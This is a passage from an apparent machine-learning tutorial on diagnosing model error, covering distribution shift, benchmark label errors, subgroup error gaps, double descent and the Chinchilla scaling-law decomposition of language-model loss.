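The Maryland case shows how a missing input can look like a changed relation. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment. When education was missing from the model's inputs, two people with the same recorded inputs therefore had different chances of a job in the two states. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that changed relations are the main cause of lost accuracy across a wide range of real shifts.

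Cai and colleagues also examined a method that trains a network to represent inputs from both places in the same way. On satellite images, it reduced the loss from changed inputs, but the loss from the changed relation grew, and the network did no better than one trained normally.

An average drop in accuracy can hide a much larger drop in one subgroup. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether any sizeable subgroup has lost much more accuracy than it should, and then which variables explain the loss. They moved a model that predicts hospital readmission from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points for a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits, both for changes in the inputs and for changes in the relation between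 inputs and readmission. The two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently. After Singh and colleagues corrected the difference, the changed inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

In another test, a model that predicts public health insurance coverage lost 13.7 points of accuracy when it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using only demographic variables, gave an AUC of 74.8. (AUC is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Retraining for everyone gave 73.0, and the original model scored 69.2. The margins of error of the two updates overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the narrower update is better.

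The emergency visits were a fault in the records, and retraining would have been the wrong response. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which raises the risk that they cancel. It can also fall because a faulty link between two database tables fills in zeros, which leaves the real risk unchanged. The recorded numbers may look the same in both cases.

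Labels often arrive months late, so engineers estimate a model's current performance from old labelled data, adjusted to resemble the new inputs. Leest and colleagues compared two such estimates of the F1 score, which combines how many cancellations the model catches with how many of its warnings are right. The table gives the average size of the estimation error:

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweight customers | Assume faulty records |
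|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The table link failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was true, and when both changes happened, neither did as well as assuming that nothing had changed. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out that infinitely many transformations could turn the old data into the new, and that identifying the real one from the data requires further assumptions. Leest and colleagues get the missing information from logs of the data pipeline, and reproduce the logged faults on labelled reference data. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates.

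Some procedures attribute any error they can't explain to the model. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for credit scoring, tests for a changed mix of borrowers and for covariate shift, and attributes the remaining gap to the model. That gap would include the effect of a broken table link, so an engineer should check the pipeline before retraining the model.

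### Wrong labels in training and in testing

Wrong labels in the training set change the model, while wrong labels in the test set change only its score.

Random mistakes in training labels mostly increase the amount of data needed. If a share v of the labels is flipped at random, the differences in risk between models are multiplied by 1 − 2v, as the label-flip formula shows. At the slow √(d/n) rate, matching the guarantee for clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2v)² times as many examples, which is about 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped and more than six times as many when 30% are. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the labellers mark every newsletter as spam, the model learns to do the same, and more labels from the same people will only reinforce the error.

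If 3% of test labels are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer has a measured error of 3%. That hardly matters for a model with 30% error, but for a model with 5% error, most of the apparent mistakes could be label errors.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets for label errors. They used confident learning, which flags examples where a trained model confidently predicts a different label, and showed each flagged example to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

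| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

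The average label error rate is 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues call this a lower bound because workers checked only the examples that the software had flagged. Some of the counted errors are not clear mistakes. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, workers agreed on the suggested replacement label for 1,428, and for another 597 they saw both the labelled object and the suggested one in the picture.

Later audits found more errors in ImageNet's labels. In ReImageNet, people annotated all 50,000 validation images from scratch. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong by that standard. With ReaL, a relabelling from 2020, the figure is 15.7%, and ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports 8.09% for a subset of 30,908 ReImageNet records. These estimates differ too much for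 the best accuracy on ImageNet to be an exact measure of how far models are from perfect.

Software that looks for label errors can miss most of them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven annotators spent about two years auditing a collection of scanned documents and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of test pages. Confident learning, one such automated method, estimated the rate at 2.0% to 6.0% and caught at most 22.8% of the wrong labels. The labels were wrong in consistent ways, so a model trained on them had learned the same mistakes.

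Label errors also affect which model an engineer picks. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had learned the labellers' habits better. The researchers calculated that if mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, the 18-layer ResNet would beat the 50-layer one on corrected labels.

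Labels are most suspect on the examples that models often get wrong. Guo collected the ImageNet images that 66 different classifiers all misclassified. Among the 1,833 with a definite annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised. Benchmark builders often keep only the examples that current models fail on, to make a harder test. One such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, took some of its images from ImageNet. By ReImageNet's annotations, 32% of those images have no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. An engineer reviewing a model's mistakes should therefore check the label before looking for a missing feature.

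### When a model works worse for one group

A model can have a low average error and still fail one group of people much more often than another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, apply the bias-variance split to the difference between two groups' error rates:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N, B and V are the noise, bias and variance for each group. They recommend a remedy for each:

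| What differs between the groups | Likely reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The inputs predict the outcome less well for one group | Measure new variables |
| Bias | The model class suits one group better | Use a more flexible or different class |
| Variance | One group has fewer examples or more varied inputs | Collect more examples, especially from that group |

Many fairness methods instead constrain the model until its error rates are equal. Suppose the lowest possible error is 15% for one group and 5% for the other. A model with equal error rates must err on at least 15% of the second group, so at least 10 percentage points of that group's error are avoidable. Adding new variables could lower the first group's 15% minimum without raising the error for either group.

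The formula is exact for the squared loss, but for error rates it has the same problem as bias and variance under the 0-1 loss. Suppose a person's outcome is positive with probability 0.7, and 60% of the trained models predict a positive outcome. The expected error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, which Chen and colleagues split into a variance of 0.4 and a weighted noise of 0.06. If every trained model predicted a positive outcome, the noise would contribute 0.3. Because the weight on the noise depends on the models, noise need not cancel when one compares two models on the same groups under the 0-1 loss, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. It is safer to split a gap in error rates into the gap in Bayes error and the gap in excess risk.

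To tell the causes apart, Chen and colleagues plot a learning curve for each group and extrapolate it. They also look for clusters of people where the gap is unusually wide, and they apply both methods to three datasets.

The Adult dataset holds census records of 32,561 people, and the task is to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. A random forest's error rate differed between men and women by 8.5 points, give or take 6.9. It missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%, which suggests that variance was part of the cause. Noise seemed to matter too, because nearest-neighbour estimates put the Bayes error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, so Chen and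 colleagues suggest recording managerial jobs in more detail.

The second dataset, MIMIC-III, has clinical notes on 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. A model used the notes from the first 48 hours to predict who would die in hospital. For cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other". More training data seemed unlikely to help them, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories. The dataset has only 832 Hispanic patients, so the 12% is based on few cancer cases.

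Their third task was to predict the star rating of 13,244 Goodreads book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The extrapolated learning curves fell to about 0.001 for both groups, so Chen and colleagues concluded that noise didn't explain the gap. But an error that low would mean that a review's words determine its rating almost perfectly, which is hard to believe, and they warn that such end points are difficult to estimate. A second experiment, in which they kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books, is more convincing. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

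Later researchers applied the same split in other settings. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) uses it where some training examples have no labels, and *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) uses it for deep image classifiers. Singh and colleagues changed more. Their 2025 tests search for the affected subgroup and look for what changed between two places, whereas Chen and colleagues start from groups named in advance, such as men and women, and assume a single distribution.

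Chen and colleagues left biased labels out of their analysis. If a hospital records an illness less reliably for one group of patients, the mistakes in its records can look like noise. New input variables wouldn't correct these mistakes, and a model that predicted the records perfectly would repeat them.

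## Do these tests still work for networks that fit their training data perfectly?

Training error is much less informative when a model makes no mistakes on its training set, which is called interpolation. On average, the best-in-class risk lies between the training error and the true risk, so with 0% training error and 14% validation error, the best model in the class could have any error from 0% to 14%. The excess risk still splits into the same parts, but the training error no longer helps to tell them apart. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) point out in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* that splitting the test error into training error and generalization gap then gives only "TestError = 0 + TestError".

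### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little a training error of zero can mean. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the results without a weight penalty or altered copies of the images:

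| Network | Weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised nearly all of the random labels but learned nothing general from them, since guessing among ten categories also gives 10%. Training took only a little longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network memorised 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

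A bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the model class must also hold for the random labels, where the gap is 90 points. Such a bound can't explain why the same Inception network has a gap of only 14 points on the real labels.

The usual diagnosis also goes wrong here, because a network with zero training error may still need a different architecture. All three networks seem to have no avoidable bias, so an engineer would collect more data or regularise. A weight penalty and randomly cropped images raised the Inception network's test accuracy by 3.3 points, and a weight penalty raised the fully connected network's by 1 point. But the Inception network was 33 points more accurate on the test set than the fully connected one, with the same photographs and about as many weights.

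When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can therefore memorise wrong labels and still learn the pattern in the right ones.

### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error falls and then rises as the model class grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the point where the model first fits its training set perfectly. They found that test error fell again beyond that point, and they named this curve double descent.

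One of their experiments used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusted only the weights on that layer's outputs, called features. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, the smallest number that could fit the digits exactly, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak. When they trained both layers on 4,000 digits, the peak came at about 40,000 weights, one for each combination of training example and output class.

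Their explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the data exactly beyond the peak, and the training method picks one with small weights. More features allow smaller weights and a smoother function. When they fitted ten points with 40 random features, their measure of weight size was 695. With 4,000 features it was 159, and the curve was visibly smoother.

Preetum Nakkiran and others later found the same pattern in deep networks. In one of their experiments, described in the lecture notes *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they trained 18-layer networks for up to 4,000 passes on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. They proposed that the peak comes where the training procedure as a whole can only just fit the sample. Larger networks and longer training make the sample easier to fit, while more examples make it harder, so the peak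 can appear as any of the three changes. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) adds that the peak is most prominent when the labels are noisy and weaker with early stopping. A medium-sized network can do worse with more data.

### A worked example with linear regression

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of d = 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, plus noise with variance σ² = 1. Let S, the sum of the squared true weights, be 1.

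The true relation is linear, so the approximation error is zero. The Bayes risk equals the noise variance, which is 1. The excess risk of a fitted model is the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the true ones.

With n examples and n > d, least squares returns the true weights plus errors caused by the noise. For each weight, the error's variance is σ² divided by the squared length of the part of that feature's column of training values that the other columns can't reproduce. The other columns take up d − 1 of the n dimensions, so this part has k = n − d + 1 independent random coordinates. The average of one over its squared length is 1/(k − 2). Adding up the d weights gives

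excess risk = σ²d/(n − d − 1)

With n < d, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. It recovers the part of the true weights that lies in the n directions that the examples cover, and sets the rest to zero. The directions are random, so the missing part averages a share 1 − n/d of S. The noise causes errors within the n directions, and their size follows from the same calculation with examples and features swapped. The two kinds of error are at right angles, so their squares add:

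excess risk = S(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1)

| Examples | Training error | Missing signal | Error from noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 0 | 11.1 | 11 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The approximation error is zero in every row, so the whole excess risk is estimation error. It grows almost sevenfold as the number of examples rises from 50 to 90. With 90 examples, the model has barely enough freedom to match every noisy outcome, and it needs large weights to do so. The squared weights sum to about 11, compared with 1 for the true weights and 1.5 for the fit to 50 examples. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove in *Two models of double descent for weak features* that the expected excess risk is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 examples.

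Between 50 and 90 examples, the bias falls from 0.25 to 0.01, while the variance rises from about 1.3 to 10. Brown and Ali attribute such peaks mainly to estimation variance, because a model that fits its training data perfectly has almost no optimization error.

In this example, the estimation error also depends heavily on which minimiser training returns. With 50 examples, adding a vector of length 10 to the fitted weights, in a direction that the examples don't cover, would leave the training error at zero but raise the excess risk by about 100. Both models are empirical risk minimisers in the same class, so the whole increase is estimation error.

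It is hard to tell from a learning curve whether a model has too little data. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives an example with 1,000 features and a noise variance of 0.01. The excess risk falls from 1 with no data to 0.19 with 900 examples, so an engineer would reasonably collect more. But the risk rises to 1.1 with 990 examples and doesn't return to 0.19 until there are about 1,050.

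Predicting zero every time has an excess risk of 1, which beats every interpolating fit in this example, so the table doesn't show that interpolation works well. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that predicting zero always beats interpolation when the features are independent and the signal is no stronger than the noise. It also describes a case where interpolation is the best choice. If each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden factors, extra features average out the measurement noise, and the error keeps falling as the model grows.

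The value of a very large model also depends on how well the engineer can choose features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider 40 examples, 100 features, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If the engineer adds features in random order, their formula gives a squared error of 1.04 with no features, 1.7 with 20 and 0.67 with all 100. If the engineer adds the most useful features first, and the squared weights decline as 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, the best model is a small one, as the textbook account predicts, with about 14 features and an error of 0.12.

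### If parameters don't limit a network, what does?

One response is to measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights. Jiao and colleagues review bounds of this kind, which hold for networks of any width as long as the weights stay within set limits. Networks within these limits can still approximate the target well, so the bounds can be meaningful even when parameters outnumber examples. They assume that training finds the empirical risk minimiser within the limits, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

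More generally, the class that training searches (the effective class) may be much smaller than the class of everything the network can represent (the nominal class). As with early stopping, the same model can be described using either class. In the regression example, the nominal class is all weight vectors and the effective class is the short ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly argues that larger networks can be more compressible than smaller ones with similar training error.

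Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give evidence that weight size can't be the whole explanation. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until they classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a wide margin. As the number of examples n grew, the test error fell as 1/n^0.43, but bounds based on weight sizes grew as n^0.68. With ten times the data, the error fell to about a third while the bounds grew almost fivefold. This mismatch was smaller when each training step used more examples.

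They also proved that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself, the approach behind the VC bounds, which limits the largest gap between training error and true risk across all models in a class. In a simplified version of one of their examples, each input has one useful coordinate, equal to 0.07 or −0.07 depending on the label (+1 or −1), and 10,000 noise coordinates that form a vector of length about 1. After one step of gradient descent on 100 examples, the weights are proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label.

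- A new example gets a score of about 0.5 in favour of the correct label from the useful coordinate. Its noise changes the score by about 0.1 either way, so the classifier is almost always right.
- A training example gets an extra 1 because its own noise is part of the weights, for a total of 1.5.
- If one reverses the sign of all the noise in the training set, each example scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the classifier gets all 100 wrong.

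The reversed dataset is as likely as the original. So for almost any sample, one of the classifiers that training could have returned does well on new data but misclassifies the whole sample. A uniform convergence bound has to cover that classifier, so it allows a gap of nearly 100 points, even if the class contains only classifiers that predict well.

The gap here is in the harmless direction, since the training error is far above the true risk. But Nagarajan and Kolter also show that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which usually cover only the harmful direction, give nearly useless guarantees in their examples. They add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation.

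### Training on fresh data

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi compare a network's test error with the test error of a second copy, instead of with its own training error. The first copy trains on a fixed dataset and reuses each example many times, while the second trains for the same number of steps but sees new examples at every step. The first copy's test error equals the second's plus a difference they call the bootstrap error.

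If one copy of a network makes 100 passes over 50,000 images, a second copy that sees only fresh images needs 5 million of them. The researchers therefore generated 6 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 and labelled them with a 98.5% accurate classifier. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights, the two copies' test errors were often within 3% of each other, although the second copy had seen 100 times as many different images.

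The comparison gives another explanation of why architecture matters. If a fully connected network can represent every function that a convolutional network can, its approximation error can't be higher. Yet when both reach almost zero training error on 50,000 images, the convolutional network does much better on new images. The standard decomposition attributes this difference to estimation error. But convolutional networks also learn faster on fresh data, where there is no training set to memorise, which suggests that their advantage comes largely from learning speed.

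The result is limited to image classification, the only task Nakkiran and colleagues tested. They stopped training both copies once the ordinary one reached 1% training error, because the fresh-data copy would keep improving afterwards. They also measured the probability each network gave to the correct label instead of its error rate. On messages that 70% of people would call spam, a perfect fresh-data classifier is wrong 30% of the time. A network that has memorised one label per message behaves more like a randomly chosen labeller and is wrong 42% of the time. Their measure gives 42% for both, so it doesn't show the difference in error rates when labels are noisy.

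### Does double descent overturn the classical picture?

Neal argued in 2019 that textbooks should stop presenting the bias-variance trade-off as universal. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) likewise contrasts double descent with the traditional understanding of test error.

Other recent work argues that less has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent doesn't contradict the bias-variance decomposition. Variance can rise near the interpolation threshold and fall again beyond it, and the U-shaped curve covers only part of that range. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* adds that double descent is at least three decades old and appears in linear models too.

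Some researchers suspect that the second descent comes from how one draws the graph. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, in their experiment with random forests, first increased the number of leaves in each tree and then, once the trees fitted the data, the number of trees, so the horizontal axis measures two different things. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) uses genetic data on drug resistance in tuberculosis to test whether classical curves return when the two vary separately.

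The peak may also matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters, which may be a poor measure, and that it isn't expected with techniques such as early stopping. The peak is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that larger image networks did better, but that the peak doesn't always appear.

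Experiments in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) suggest that the double descent peak comes largely from relying on one overconfident network, though Cheng and Spiegel still call double descent poorly understood in modern deep learning. They compared ordinary training with an approximate Bayesian method, which averages the predictions of many networks that explain the data well. Only ordinary training produced a pronounced peak. On random labels, its log loss at the peak was about four times that of the averaged predictions, which stayed near log 10, the loss from giving ten categories equal probability.

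*Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) shows that Bayesian estimators can also have a second descent. The results may be compatible, because a Bayesian method depends on its prior. In the regression example, a prior that allowed enormous weights would give almost the minimum-norm fit, with the same peak.

Most of this dispute is about the U-shaped curve of test error against model size. No experiment can overturn the split into approximation and estimation error, because it is an identity. The experiments do refute the rule that a model with zero training error has overfitted and needs a smaller hypothesis class.

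### What an engineer can still measure

Tuning the regularisation is the cheapest test. For the regression example, the formula that Hastie and colleagues derive for the best possible penalty on squared weights simplifies to

excess risk ≈ (√(1 + 4γ²) − 1)/(2γ), where γ = d/n

| Examples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
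| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The peak disappears, and more data helps at every size. The engineer doesn't need to know the best penalty in advance, because Hastie and colleagues prove that for large problems it is enough to choose it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example with a model trained on all the others. If tuning removes most of the error, as it does at 90 examples, the cause was estimation error, even though the training error didn't show it.

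Learning curves of validation error also still work, but the engineer should retune the regularisation at each sample size. Otherwise, the curve may rise only because the sample is approaching the largest size the model can fit perfectly. Trying a larger network is a useful check, because enlarging a model near the peak in validation error can improve it.

With enough data, the engineer can run a small version of the fresh-data comparison. Given 500,000 examples, they could train one copy of the network on 50,000 of them for ten passes and another on all 500,000 for one pass. If the copy trained on repeated data is much worse, more data or regularisation should help. If the two are about equally bad, more data will help only if the network also trains for longer, and a faster-learning architecture or a better optimizer may help more.

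Engineers can train a model on random labels to check whether its low training error is evidence that it will do well on new data. Suppose a model that chooses between two answers can fit random labels on its training inputs with at most 55% accuracy, 5 points better than guessing. Learning theory then limits its generalization gap on the real labels to about 10 points, twice that margin, plus a small allowance for sampling. This assumes that training finds the best fit to the random labels. If the model fits random labels perfectly, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out, so engineers have to rely on the other tests.

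## Can the loss of a language model be split into the same parts?

Large language models rarely fit their training data perfectly, because they read most of it only once during pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Each batch is new when the model reaches it, so its loss is a fair estimate of the loss on other text from the same sources. Researchers have fitted a formula to such losses, and its terms resemble the Bayes, approximation and estimation errors. If the match were exact, a company could work out whether its next model needs more text or more parameters, and how much further the loss could fall.

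### What pretraining loss measures

A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Its log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the actual tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where one of these probabilities is that of "chocolate" after "I really like". If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is (0.69 + 2.30 + 0.11)/3, or about 1.03 nats per token. Some researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (here 2.8).

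The loss also measures how well the model compresses text. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a model's probabilities can be turned into a code that stores the text in almost exactly as many bits as the total loss in base 2. At a loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token, 1,000 tokens take up about 350 bytes.

Under log loss, the irreducible part is the conditional entropy of the next token, meaning the uncertainty that remains once the earlier tokens are known. This uncertainty is much higher after "My favourite food is" than after "The Eiffel Tower is in".

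Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the first attempt to measure this floor with long contexts. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked a person to guess the next letter of a passage until they got it right. When the person could see the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100. An identical twin who made the same guesses in the same order could rebuild the passage from the number of guesses each letter took, so these numbers carry as much information as the text. Shannon used them to calculate that the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The upper limit holds no matter how badly the person guesses, but the lower limit assumes the best possible guesser.

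### A formula with three terms

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

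The paper's appendix derives this form from the same identity as the split of excess risk. With f_class as the best transformer (the standard design for language models) of size N and f_out as the model that training returns, it reads

L(f_out) = L(f_Bayes) + [L(f_class) − L(f_Bayes)] + [L(f_out) − L(f_class)]

- The constant E stands for the Bayes risk, which the appendix calls the "entropy of natural text".
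- The parameter term A/N^α stands for the approximation error.
- The token term B/D^β stands for the estimation error plus the optimization error. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a single pass over the data never reaches the empirical risk minimiser, so they don't separate the two.

The identity is exact, but the formula adds assumptions about how fast each bracketed term shrinks. Theory for two-layer networks suggests that the approximation error is proportional to 1/√N, and theory for one-pass training suggests that the remaining error falls no faster than 1/√D. Both fitted exponents are well below ½, so the errors actually fall more slowly than 1/√N and 1/√D.

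The formula also assumes that the token term doesn't depend on the size of the model. In the classical bounds, a richer class has a larger estimation error, as in Barron's bound for networks with more nodes. In this formula, a larger model always has a lower loss, so the only reason to train a smaller one is cost. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a company with a fixed budget must trade parameters for tokens. This makes pretraining a large-scale problem in Bottou and Bousquet's sense. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between estimation error, from too few tokens, and misspecification error, from too few parameters.

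### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the formula's implications by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens with a similar amount of computing. The table applies the fitted constants to both models and to a hypothetical small model trained on as much text as Chinchilla.

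| | Small model | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Constant | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter term | 0.354 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Token term | 0.163 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 2.21 | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Gain from doubling the parameters | 0.074 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Gain from doubling the tokens | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.029 |

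Doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of training text doubles the training compute, so the last two rows show which change would help each model more. The small model would benefit more from extra parameters. Doubling the text would lower Gopher's loss four times as much as doubling its parameters. Chinchilla would also benefit more from extra text.

For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for Gopher's budget was 40 billion parameters. Two other methods gave larger sizes, and the team chose 70 billion, from the top of the range.

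Chinchilla did beat Gopher. On WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75. That is a difference in loss of 0.08, while the formula predicts 0.06 for its own corpus. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. But not all of the improvement came from a better balance of model size and training text. Hoffmann and colleagues had also switched to a better optimizer, and they warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test text.

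### The constant changes with the fit

The largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and the longest run used about 500 billion tokens. For a model of that size trained on that many tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.05, which is 0.36 above the constant. The constant is therefore a guess about the loss with unlimited parameters and text.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the original data and fitted the same formula again. Their result differs substantially from the published one, which they found does not describe the data adequately. Separately, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results on C4, a collection of web pages. These are the three fits applied to a model of Chinchilla's size and training length:

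| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| Token term | 0.163 | 0.075 | 0.077 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

The C4 column describes different text, so its constant should differ. The other two columns are fits to the same experiments and predict similar losses, but the avoidable part falls from 0.25 in the original fit to 0.16 in the refit. The advice on scaling also changes, because the original fit predicts that doubling Chinchilla's tokens would lower its loss 1.6 times as much as doubling its parameters, while the refit predicts about equal gains.

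Two fits can agree closely on the total loss but disagree on its parts because the terms shrink very slowly. With an exponent of 0.28, halving the token term takes about 12 times as many tokens. Over the range the experiments cover, a slowly shrinking term added to a low constant gives much the same loss as a faster-shrinking term added to a higher constant. The original fit and the refit give losses of 2.05 and 2.06 for the model with 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, but 1.69 and 1.82 for unlimited parameters and tokens.

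The advice to scale parameters and training tokens together is more robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with the computing budget C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If the budget grows a thousandfold, this ratio roughly doubles with the original exponents and falls by about 16% with the refitted ones, both small changes for such a large increase. An engineer can therefore trust the fit to divide a computing budget between the two, while doubting its estimate of the floor, E. Later papers, such as *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), still call E the irreducible error.

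### What the token term mixes together

When a model is trained on each token once, more tokens mean both a larger sample and more training steps. The formula has a single D for both, so it can't predict what happens when a company runs out of new text and trains on the old text again, which adds steps but no examples.

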